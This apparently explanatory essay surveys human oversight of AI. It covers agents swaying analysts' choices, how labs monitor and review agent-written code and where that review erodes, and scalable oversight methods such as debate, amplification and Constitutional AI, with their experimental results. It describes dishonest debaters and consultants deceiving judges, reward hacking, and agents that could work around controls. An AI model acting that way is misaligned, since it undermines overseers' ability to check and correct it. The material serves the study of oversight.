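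The trial establishes that the draws controlled the result. Because they were random, nothing about the farms or the analysts can explain why the choices matched them. Each analyst may have had good reasons for her choice, but she would probably have found good reasons for the opposite one if the coin had landed the other way. Similarly, a judge who hears a competent lawyer for only one side may reason well, but whoever decided which lawyer could speak still controls the verdict.

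The 86% figure can't show why the analysts went along. Some may have found the arguments convincing, while others may have assumed that the agent knew best. The agent was also doing much of the coding, so accepting its preferred method may have been less work than asking for another. Analysts who are persuaded by good arguments should resist bad ones, but those who defer or want to save effort might accept bad ones too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have the agent sometimes argue for a clearly wrong option and measure how much agreement falls. In this trial, the agents had instructions to drop any position that the data clearly contradicted.

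Other experiments did use bad advice. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments with 3,132 participants by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi, released in July. People answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw a deliberately wrong AI suggestion, they became much less willing to say they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. This is worrying, but trained analysts might do better, since the participants found the questions hard and had no dataset to test the suggestion against.

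The trial may also overstate the agents' influence in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their influence, and they studied only one task, one profession and one model. But ordinary use could be worse in one respect, because a popular model's real preferences would push all its users in the same direction.

Suppose 20 teams would split evenly between two methods if they worked without agents. If they all used agents that favoured the same method as strongly as in the trial, about 17 would choose it. Someone reading their papers might mistake this for independent agreement. If the agents favoured the method half as strongly, between 13 and 14 teams would still choose it.

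Such choices can determine the conclusion of a study. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites earlier projects in which independent teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data and regularly reached conflicting conclusions. It also shows that fully autonomous AI analysts can reproduce a similar diversity of analyses at low cost. So agents can choose different methods, and a team could use several agents to find out how much its conclusion depends on such choices.

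Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest having agents present the case for both options, asking experts for their opinion before the agent gives its own, and choosing explicitly which decisions people should keep. Asking experts first takes little effort and leaves a record of who changed their mind. But it probably isn't enough on its own, since the analysts who had stated a preference still abandoned it in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

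Working without an agent has drawbacks too. Another 11 analysts did the task alone. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 with one. Because these 11 chose to work alone and had less experience on average, the agent may not explain the difference. But if it explains even part of it, an analyst who refused help to protect her independence could produce worse work.

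### How companies review work written by agents

The analysts in the trial had about an hour for a single problem, whereas reviewers at AI companies have to get through a continuous stream of code. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a June 2026 analysis of how such companies organise this work, by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks. The researchers applied three safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI developer, which they constructed from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These methods are used to find problems that can arise even when every part of an organisation does its job correctly.

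One of their concerns resembles what happened in the trial. An agent that submits code for review includes its own account of what it did and why. Reviewers who read this account, even good ones, tend to go along with the stated intent and review the code less independently. A company could ask them to form a view of the code before reading the explanation, but that would take longer.

Reviewers are already short of time. The analysis describes how review requirements stay the same while the number of proposed code changes rises. If a team has 30 hours a week for review, 60 changes get half an hour each, but 240 get only seven and a half minutes. The standard of review can fall this way without anyone deciding to lower it. Permission exceptions accumulate in much the same way, and companies trim monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each step can look sensible because it saves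 time or reduces pointless alerts.

AI monitors do most of the reading. OpenAI says a frontier model monitors around 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. According to the analysis, both companies did this review after an agent's session had ended, so a reviewer might have approved the code before the result came in.

Reviewers' standards can also change as agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, because reviewers get used to the agents' work and judge new work by it. If the agents consistently overlook something, the tests they write may not check for it either.

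It can also be unclear who is responsible for important tasks. The researchers found no named person or team in the public record for several of them, including pausing or restricting a model and assessing catastrophic risk from its internal use, though companies may well have assigned these privately. The analysis relies on public descriptions of how things should work, so it is better for identifying questions to ask than for establishing what goes wrong inside a particular company. One of its methods also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, which wouldn't hold if an agent were deliberately working around its controls. The researchers propose that companies publish summary figures on how their oversight is working and give the full data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

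### Do people check as much as they intend to?

People who know AI systems well often say they would check the output. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people at a technical university in Milan, most of them computer science students, to watch seven short videos and look at AI answers to questions about them. After each video, participants said what they would do in a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI but verify its output 59% of the time, to reject its help 29% of the time and to delegate fully 12% of the time. Even when they gave the system the highest trust rating, they chose to verify in 37 of 64 cases.

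But their caution seemed to weaken as they went on. With each further task, the odds of choosing a more hands-off policy rose by about 22%, after adjusting for trust. Over the whole session of about fifteen minutes, the odds rose about 3.3-fold. The finding is exploratory, and tiredness or growing familiarity could explain it. The study also measured only intentions, which may not match behaviour, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial would probably also have said that they'd think critically about the agent's advice.

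Usage records give a more mixed picture. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps and let the agent work for longer, but they also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. This may be a better use of their attention than clicking "approve" on every action. But it works only when a problem looks unusual, so users are unlikely to interrupt when the agent gives a reasonable argument for a reasonable method.

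### Whether reviewers keep the skill to review

Reviewers also need to recognise mistakes, a skill they usually learned by doing the work that agents are now taking over. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people in depth. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that employees worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code. One said that it gets harder to take the time to learn something properly when producing results is so quick and easy. Others noticed that less experienced colleagues brought them fewer questions because they now asked Claude first.

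At the time, staff said that they could fully delegate between 0% and 20% of their work, mainly tasks that were boring or easy to verify. Delegating these tasks makes sense for someone who already knows the job, but beginners may learn best by doing them, because they can tell when they have made a mistake.

The survey recorded worries but did not measure skill. There is some evidence of how skill might be lost. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) cites research in which people who used AI became less engaged with their work and put less effort into it. A modest loss of skill could matter a great deal. In Azevedo's example, a reviewer who caught 55% of errors instead of 65% would miss the target even if she checked everything.

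Anthropic's economic research found that people with more knowledge of a field got Claude to do more work per instruction and succeeded more often, although experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. The research counted a session as successful if there was evidence, such as passing tests, that the person had accomplished what they set out to do. Expertise might make a larger difference on work without such tests, where reviewers have to rely on their own understanding.

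### What scientists want to keep for themselves

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that builds AI models, asked 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences where they would welcome agents and what could go wrong. It published the findings in November 2026 as *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Many of the scientists were glad to hand over processing large datasets, coding, documenting procedures and repetitive administration. They hoped this would give them more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

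They were more reluctant to give up control over how an agent reaches a result and how people evaluate it. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Even a technically correct result might be unusable if nobody could inspect how the agent produced it, or if the agent had opened confidential files without permission. Several scientists checked AI answers against the original publications. Some worried about tools that retrieve only studies that support a preferred hypothesis, an error that checking the cited studies wouldn't reveal. A reviewer also has to know what the agent left out, just as the analysts in the trial needed to know what their agent left out about the option it wasn't defending.

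Some interviewees also wanted to protect their own expertise. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach later. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible for it had learned nothing from it.

The answers of seventeen people from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys can't be generalised to all scientists. They also show what these people want to control, but not how much control they would keep after an hour with an agent. The analysts in the trial did keep the final decision, and many considered it their own.

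### The human standard is unstable too

It is harder to measure how far an agent shifts people's judgement if that judgement also changes on its own. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether it does with 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, participants rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10. The human-written idea came from a recent paper in the participant's field and was the same both times, which participants didn't know.

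The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher on average in the second round, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence for a general drift towards leniency is weak, despite the paper's title. There is much stronger evidence that individual ratings are unstable. Their test-retest reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that persists from one round to the next, was 0.59 (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). If a scientist rated an idea three points above average, her next rating of it would, on average, be only about 1.8 points above. Her rating would have to change by more than 4.4 points before one could confidently call it a real change of opinion rather than noise.

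The weight the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other criteria stayed about the same, even though they scored the same idea differently on those criteria. Their scores for clarity were among the least consistent.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI judge to the first round of ratings and had it select ideas for the second. The second selection seemed better, but the gain disappeared once they corrected for the change in how participants rated the repeated idea. There wasn't much room for improvement, since on average almost three of the six ideas were the same in both rounds. Without the repeated idea, the team could have mistaken a change in the participants for an improvement in the AI system.

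Unstable ratings also limit how well an AI judge can appear to perform. If a judge captured everything stable in a scientist's ratings and nothing else, its scores would correlate at only about 0.77 (the square root of the ratings' reliability, 0.59) with any single round of her ratings. Training it to match those ratings more closely would teach it her momentary impressions. Averaging two ratings from different days would raise their reliability to about 0.74 but take twice as much of her time.

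## How are scalable oversight methods meant to work?

Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. A statistician might need a week to find the mistake in a long analysis, but only ten minutes to confirm it once someone has pointed to the right line. Most scalable oversight methods have AI systems search for flaws and a person confirm them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the underlying assumption more generally: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper notes that this doesn't hold when the answer to a question is just "yes" or "no", because someone who can't work out the answer can't check it either. Asking for an explanation usually helps, because people can follow reasoning that they couldn't have come up with.

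### Critiques that help a person judge

The simplest method gives the person judging the work a model's critique of it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise those summaries. In one example, a summary described the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. A reader who had missed this could confirm it from the end of the story, which names Minecraft.

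The training had several rounds:

1. People wrote summaries, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote new summaries. People marked which ones had flaws and described the flaws.
3. The model learned from these descriptions to write critiques itself, and people marked which of its critiques were valid and helpful.
4. The researchers trained the next model on all of this data together.

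An evaluator then sees the model's critiques next to the answer, decides which are right and judges the answer herself. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws.

The method assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer unaided. In the flattery project, a critic might report that most of the forty answers the agent dropped were flattering. The team could check this in an hour by reading them. If the critic instead said that the result probably wouldn't hold for a larger model, the team would have much less to check it against.

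When a model critiques answers for human evaluators, the evaluators still make the final judgement, but the critiques largely determine what they examine. Saunders and colleagues therefore used the same network to write answers and critiques, so that the critic could detect any mistake the writer could. But the critic also has to explain the mistake, and the researchers found no clear trend of models' ability to explain flaws catching up with their ability to recognise flawed answers as the models grew. An evaluator who gets no critique might conclude that the answer is sound when the model has only failed to explain what is wrong with it.

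### Recursive reward modelling

Ordinary reward modelling, the first stage of RLHF, needs people who can evaluate the finished work. Leike and colleagues, who were mostly at DeepMind, proposed building up to harder work in steps, with each agent helping people evaluate the next. Training an agent to write research papers might go like this:

1. People train an assistant, A₁, on narrow jobs that they can evaluate themselves, such as checking whether an experiment followed its description.
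2. A second agent, A₂, writes papers. For each paper, A₁ reports on whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the conclusions match the results and whether the work is new.
3. A person reads these reports and rates the paper. A reward model learns to predict her ratings, and A₂ trains to score highly on it.
4. A₂ then helps her evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₃, and so on.

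This works only if helping to evaluate a task is simpler than doing it, at every level, and if the reports cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether A₂ dropped inconvenient data, A₂ can get higher ratings by dropping it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list the aspects to assess and another point out what the list omits. That might catch more gaps, but it also lets the agents influence what counts as a good paper.

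Whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next is an open question. Suppose each round adds errors to 1% of evaluations and multiplies the errors inherited from the previous round by some factor. If the factor is 0.5, because people catch half of the assistant's mistakes, the error rate levels off at 2%. If it is 1.5, because each agent learns to exploit its evaluator's mistakes, the rate reaches about 13% in the fifth round. Leike and colleagues hope that training could dampen errors, for example by using several assistants or having agents look for mistakes. If the errors stayed bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole series of agents is aligned, reasoning from each agent to the next.

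The person does a smaller share of the work with every round. Leike and colleagues compare her role to instructing a chief executive whose managers evaluate everyone below them. She still gives the final rating, but she bases it on reports that themselves depend on other reports. Much of the real authority over what counts as good work therefore passes to the assistants, even though she formally keeps it.

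### Iterated amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which a person shows how to break a hard question into easier ones, and nobody has to evaluate the finished work. If the question is whether retraining reduced flattery, she might ask how many flattering answers the model gave before and after retraining, whether the AI judge's marks agree with a careful reading of twenty answers, and whether anyone dropped data before counting. Copies of a model, X, answer these subquestions, and she combines their answers into an answer to the original question.

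In the amplification step, the person and the copies of X together should give better answers than X alone. X then learns to give the combined answer directly, a step usually called distillation. The improved X can answer harder subquestions, so the next combined answer should be better still. If every question splits into five, four levels of splitting produce 625 small questions, but nobody has to work through them all at once because X learns one level at a time. Christiano and colleagues say that if all goes well, X ends up approximating "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person.

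Four processes run in parallel to make this affordable:

- The person answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records her subquestions and final answers.
- A second model, H′, learns to imitate these decisions.
- H′ takes her place and works with copies of X to answer many more questions.
- X trains on those answers.

The method depends on people being able to split difficult questions into parts that are easier to answer. This seems realistic for checking a data analysis, but less obviously so for recognising that a line of research is a dead end, which may require considering many things together. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model trained this way learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The experiments needed tens of thousands of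 example decompositions, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary training. Because they used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person, they could not show whether people can decompose real research questions.

The person has to take part because the method has no outside measure of a good answer. She keeps the judgement of what counts as good, which is implicit in which subquestions she asks and how she weighs the answers. X takes over answering the subquestions, and H′ soon takes over most of the work of splitting questions and combining answers. X can also reach its answers differently from the decomposition it learned from. It might learn a shortcut that she would not have approved, even though it usually gives the same answer as her steps.

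### Debate

In debate, two models compete to convince a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and the models train by debating each other many times, much as Go programs train by playing themselves.

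Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies should usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and training should make both debaters honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

Suppose a model called Alice reports that the retrained copy in the flattery project flattered in 90 of its 1,000 answers. Another copy of the same model, Bob, says the count is wrong. The team's rule is that an answer that ends by praising a weak plan is flattering even if it opens with an objection, and Bob counts 120 such answers. The judge doesn't have time to read 1,000 answers, so she asks Alice for separate counts for the first and second halves, which have to add up to 90. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob says which one, Alice splits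 that half again, and they continue.

| Answers in dispute | Alice's count | Bob's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 90 | 120 |
| 501–1,000 | 47 | 66 |
| 501–750 | 22 | 33 |
| 626–750 | 12 | 19 |
| 626–688 | 5 | 9 |
| 657–688 | 3 | 5 |
| 657–672 | 1 | 3 |
| 665–672 | 1 | 2 |
| 665–668 | 0 | 1 |
| 667–668 | 0 | 1 |
| 668 | 0 | 1 |

After ten splits, they disagree about a single answer. The judge reads answer 668, which questions the budget in its first sentence and then calls the plan excellent. The answer counts as flattering under the team's rule, so Alice loses. The judge has checked ten sums and read one answer. If Alice's count had been right, Bob could not have won, because every split would have led to an answer Alice had classified correctly. With a million answers, they would have needed only twenty splits.

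The verdict shows that Alice's exact count was wrong, but not whether the right count is 91 or 120. The team probably cares more about whether the retraining made a real difference. Alice could instead claim that at most 110 answers were flattering and give an upper limit for each half.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this halving procedure with a debate about the number of primes below some limit. They also describe a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they argue until they disagree about one inference. The inference might be that a construction must be unique because it is the "left adjoint" of something unique, and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a left adjoint is can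 still see that this follows. Alice can't then dispute the earlier statements, because she said that the lemma was the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, because it is unclear how reliably people can check logic that contains words they don't understand.

The judge decides the last step and applies her own standard to it, such as what counts as flattery. The debaters choose which step reaches her, and she accepts the other steps because neither debater disputed them. She also has to see the real evidence at the end, since a debate about what answer 668 says would be useless if she couldn't read that answer. There may be too many debates for people to judge, so Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates.

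*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can use accurate statements and reach the right verdict on the disputed step without controlling what else the debaters convey to the judge. Alice could lose the argument about answer 668 and still leave the judge with a favourable impression of the retraining, much as the agents in Anthropic's trial influenced analysts without altering the data.

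### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues support debate with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. The problems H can decide depend on the help it gets.

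| What the judge considers | What has to be true for a "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One proposed answer, x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An answer and one rebuttal, y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate with polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. For example, it can be very hard to find a round trip that visits every city in a network exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is easy.

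PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A winning first move has to work against every possible reply, and a list of all possible games would be far too long for anyone to check. But if two perfect players play one game from that position, the judge only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

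According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer. A judge who checks a single proposed answer unaided can decide only problems in NP. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

The proof treats the last formula in the table as a game. Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and tries to make H say "yes", while Bob chooses those marked ∀ and tries to make it say "no". The formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does, so one game between perfect players shows whether it is true.

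Optimal play therefore assumes that each debater finds a winning move whenever there is one, however much computation this takes. In a debate about how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰, the judge has to follow 200 splits and test one number, but an honest Alice has to know the exact count. Computing it would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, steps with the best method the paper cites. The theorem also assumes that H never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

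Real training also has to produce debaters that play well enough. Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Both debaters might become honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could start lying again and win. They also leave open whether nearly optimal play would be nearly honest. The debaters have to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may get away with lies. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find it especially worrying that debate needs one of the two debaters to be truthful.

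The theorem also addresses only one advantage that AI systems might have over people, which is greater computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems may differ from people more in the facts they have learned than in their computing power. Splitting a long calculation into steps lets a judge check one of them, but doesn't necessarily help her check a fact about the world that only the models have learned.

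### What doubly-efficient debate improves

In the original theorem, the honest debater may need an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that remove this requirement for tasks that can be done in polynomial time. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs only on the order of T log T steps to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. When human verdicts are consistent, the number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the task is.

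The main technique is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the work. The other, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the judge question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate, which makes it harder for a debater to keep a false story consistent.

These debate protocols allow some of the steps to be human judgements. Complexity theorists already knew how a single untrusted system could prove any result in PSPACE to a weak verifier, but those proofs require an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. A second debater avoids this problem because the dispute can end with a question that the judge puts to a person. Chen and colleagues show that a single system can be enough if the conclusion would stay the same even when a small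 share ε of the human judgements were wrong. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the number of judgements the verifier has to check grows in proportion to 1/ε and doesn't depend on how many the task uses.

People also disagree with each other, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by having the debater predict how often people would give a particular verdict. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. A model searches the literature, excludes studies with clear flaws, keeps randomised trials that last at least six weeks, and analyses the results. Suppose it excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If a second model disputes this estimate, human raters assess that one study instead of the whole literature. The first model wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close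 enough to 75%, and otherwise the second model wins.

The number of ratings the protocol needs grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to human judgements. If the chance of each verdict changed by at most one percentage point, the chance of reaching the conclusion would change by less than K points. The protocol saves effort only when K is well below √T, where T is the number of steps in the project. For a project of 10,000 steps, K would have to be well below 100. A conclusion that depended heavily on every step would need too many ratings.

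The debate theorems require a written argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time. They don't cover a model that recognises a promising experiment but can't explain why it is promising. They also treat human judgement as the standard. The protocol tolerates disagreement between raters, but if most raters make the same mistake, the debater who predicts that mistake wins. Debate helps when people have too little time, but it isn't by itself a complete solution for tasks that are hard to supervise.

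People also judge debates only during training. The trained models still debate when they answer real questions, but users accept the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw, which leaves the remaining judgement to the second model.

The judge may need to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (single yes-or-no values) the judge must inspect. For a calculation with a million elementary logical steps, 23 bits are enough. About 20 locate the alleged error, and three give the values needed to check it. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and a person judging a step in a research project would have to read much more than three bits.

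### Conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence

Research conclusions often depend on many uncertain findings, so one wrong finding shouldn't decide a debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for such cases and illustrates it with an AI agent, Alice, that carries out a social-science project. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. People would accept this if most published papers on the subject supported the assumption, and Alice reports that two-thirds of them do. If at most half actually do, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she listed as supporting it. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of the listed papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false report. After sixteen independent picks, the chance is about 99%.

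If Alice instead claimed that 50 of 99 papers supported her, a single misreported paper could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Bob can therefore object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. An honest Alice has to find an argument that doesn't depend on any one uncertain judgement. This requirement is sensible, but it excludes some true conclusions whose evidence is closely balanced.

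The disputed paper may need an argument of its own, so the debate can continue to deeper levels. With three levels and the same odds at each, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim each time they run the debate. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean checking 970,299 parts. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only obtain human judgements and has no other information about how people make them.

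The protocol covers the same class of problems as an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate. Both address the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw so well that an equally capable opponent can't find it.

### AI feedback against written principles

People hand over the most judgement when a model applies written principles by itself. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method at Anthropic to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. They began with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, then trained it further in two stages.

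In the first stage, the model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then had it criticise its answer according to a principle picked at random from a short list, and rewrite the answer. The model could repeat this several times with different principles. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers.

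The second stage was RLHF with an AI judge in place of the human raters. For each harmful request, a model chose which of two answers better followed a principle. The reward model learned from these choices and from human choices about which answers were more helpful. For harmlessness, the r in the RLHF formula therefore tracked a model's choices when given a principle.

People wrote roughly ten principles and a few worked examples, whereas RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human comparisons. People still judged what was helpful, but the model decided what each principle meant in each case and which answer was less harmful. If the flattery team used the principle "choose the answer that flatters the user less", a model would decide whether an opening objection followed by praise counts as flattery. The team might never see that decision, even though it could determine what the assistant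 learns.

The method assumes that the model applies the principles as their writers would. Bai and colleagues say that AI supervision could work for very capable systems if the supervisor's abilities keep up with theirs and the supervisor remains aligned with what people want. They also warn that AI supervision automates decisions further and may obscure them. But they argue that it can be more transparent than RLHF in one respect, because people can read ten principles but can't summarise tens of thousands of human choices. They had the model write out its reasoning for some comparisons to make its decisions easier to follow. People can then inspect individual decisions, but they still have to choose which ones to read.

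Developers can combine AI feedback with the other methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) supplements AI feedback with a critique of each answer, and reports less reward hacking than with AI feedback alone. The critique, like a second AI reviewer, helps only where it points out something the judge would have missed.

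## How well have these methods worked in experiments?

Researchers can't easily tell whether oversight has worked when people can't tell whether an answer is right. Sandwiching, a design that Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a task that experts can judge well and on which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end.

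In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get good medical advice from a language model without consulting doctors or the medical literature. Doctors then assess the advice. If it is poor, the non-experts change their method and try again. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, because people who supervise a more capable system may have no experts to correct them.

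### Questioning an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching test on language models. In a deliberately simple setup, people answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions at levels from secondary school to professional. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. The researchers used an answer key in place of experts.

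| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The conversations closed slightly more than half of the gap between unaided people and experts. Participants found their own ways of checking the assistant. They asked about each answer option separately, restarted the chat to see whether the assistant would contradict itself, and requested quotations they could look up in the story.

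On MMLU, however, participants' average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, and they went from slightly underrating themselves to slightly overrating themselves. Even when the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

The experiment was also small. Five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing better alone than the model did. Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. They improved little during the task, but people who supervise a system on questions nobody can answer won't have that feedback.

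### When the judge can't read the text

Early debate experiments used the same kind of story but hid it from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were people, most of them students from New York University's debating team. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time.

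Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have settled the question. In a debate, the opponent could quote that passage. The debaters needed to reveal only 3.5% of the story on average.

With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were about as accurate in debates (78%) as in consultancies (80%). GPT-4 used less evidence than the students and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often in consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than in those where it argued for the right one (74%). Debate is supposed to protect judges from skilful deception, and GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving them for that protection to be needed.

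A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results from AI debaters. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the most persuasive.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

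More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. This supports the premise of debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the opponent can quote a passage from the story that contradicts the lie.

Much of the benefit comes from hiding the story from the judge. She knows almost nothing that would help her choose, so one genuine quotation can take her from a guess to near certainty, and both debaters have good reason to find the best quotations for her. Her choices can therefore improve even if she gets no better at weighing evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

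### When the judge can see everything

Debate helps a judge less when she can see the whole problem. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments from hidden texts to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involve images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes debate's gains over consultancy on these new tasks as smaller. On tasks without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

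*Debate Helps Weak Judges* tests debate on coding problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Both debaters argue for what they believe. This makes consultancy a stronger competitor to debate, because the consultant no longer has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution.

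| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

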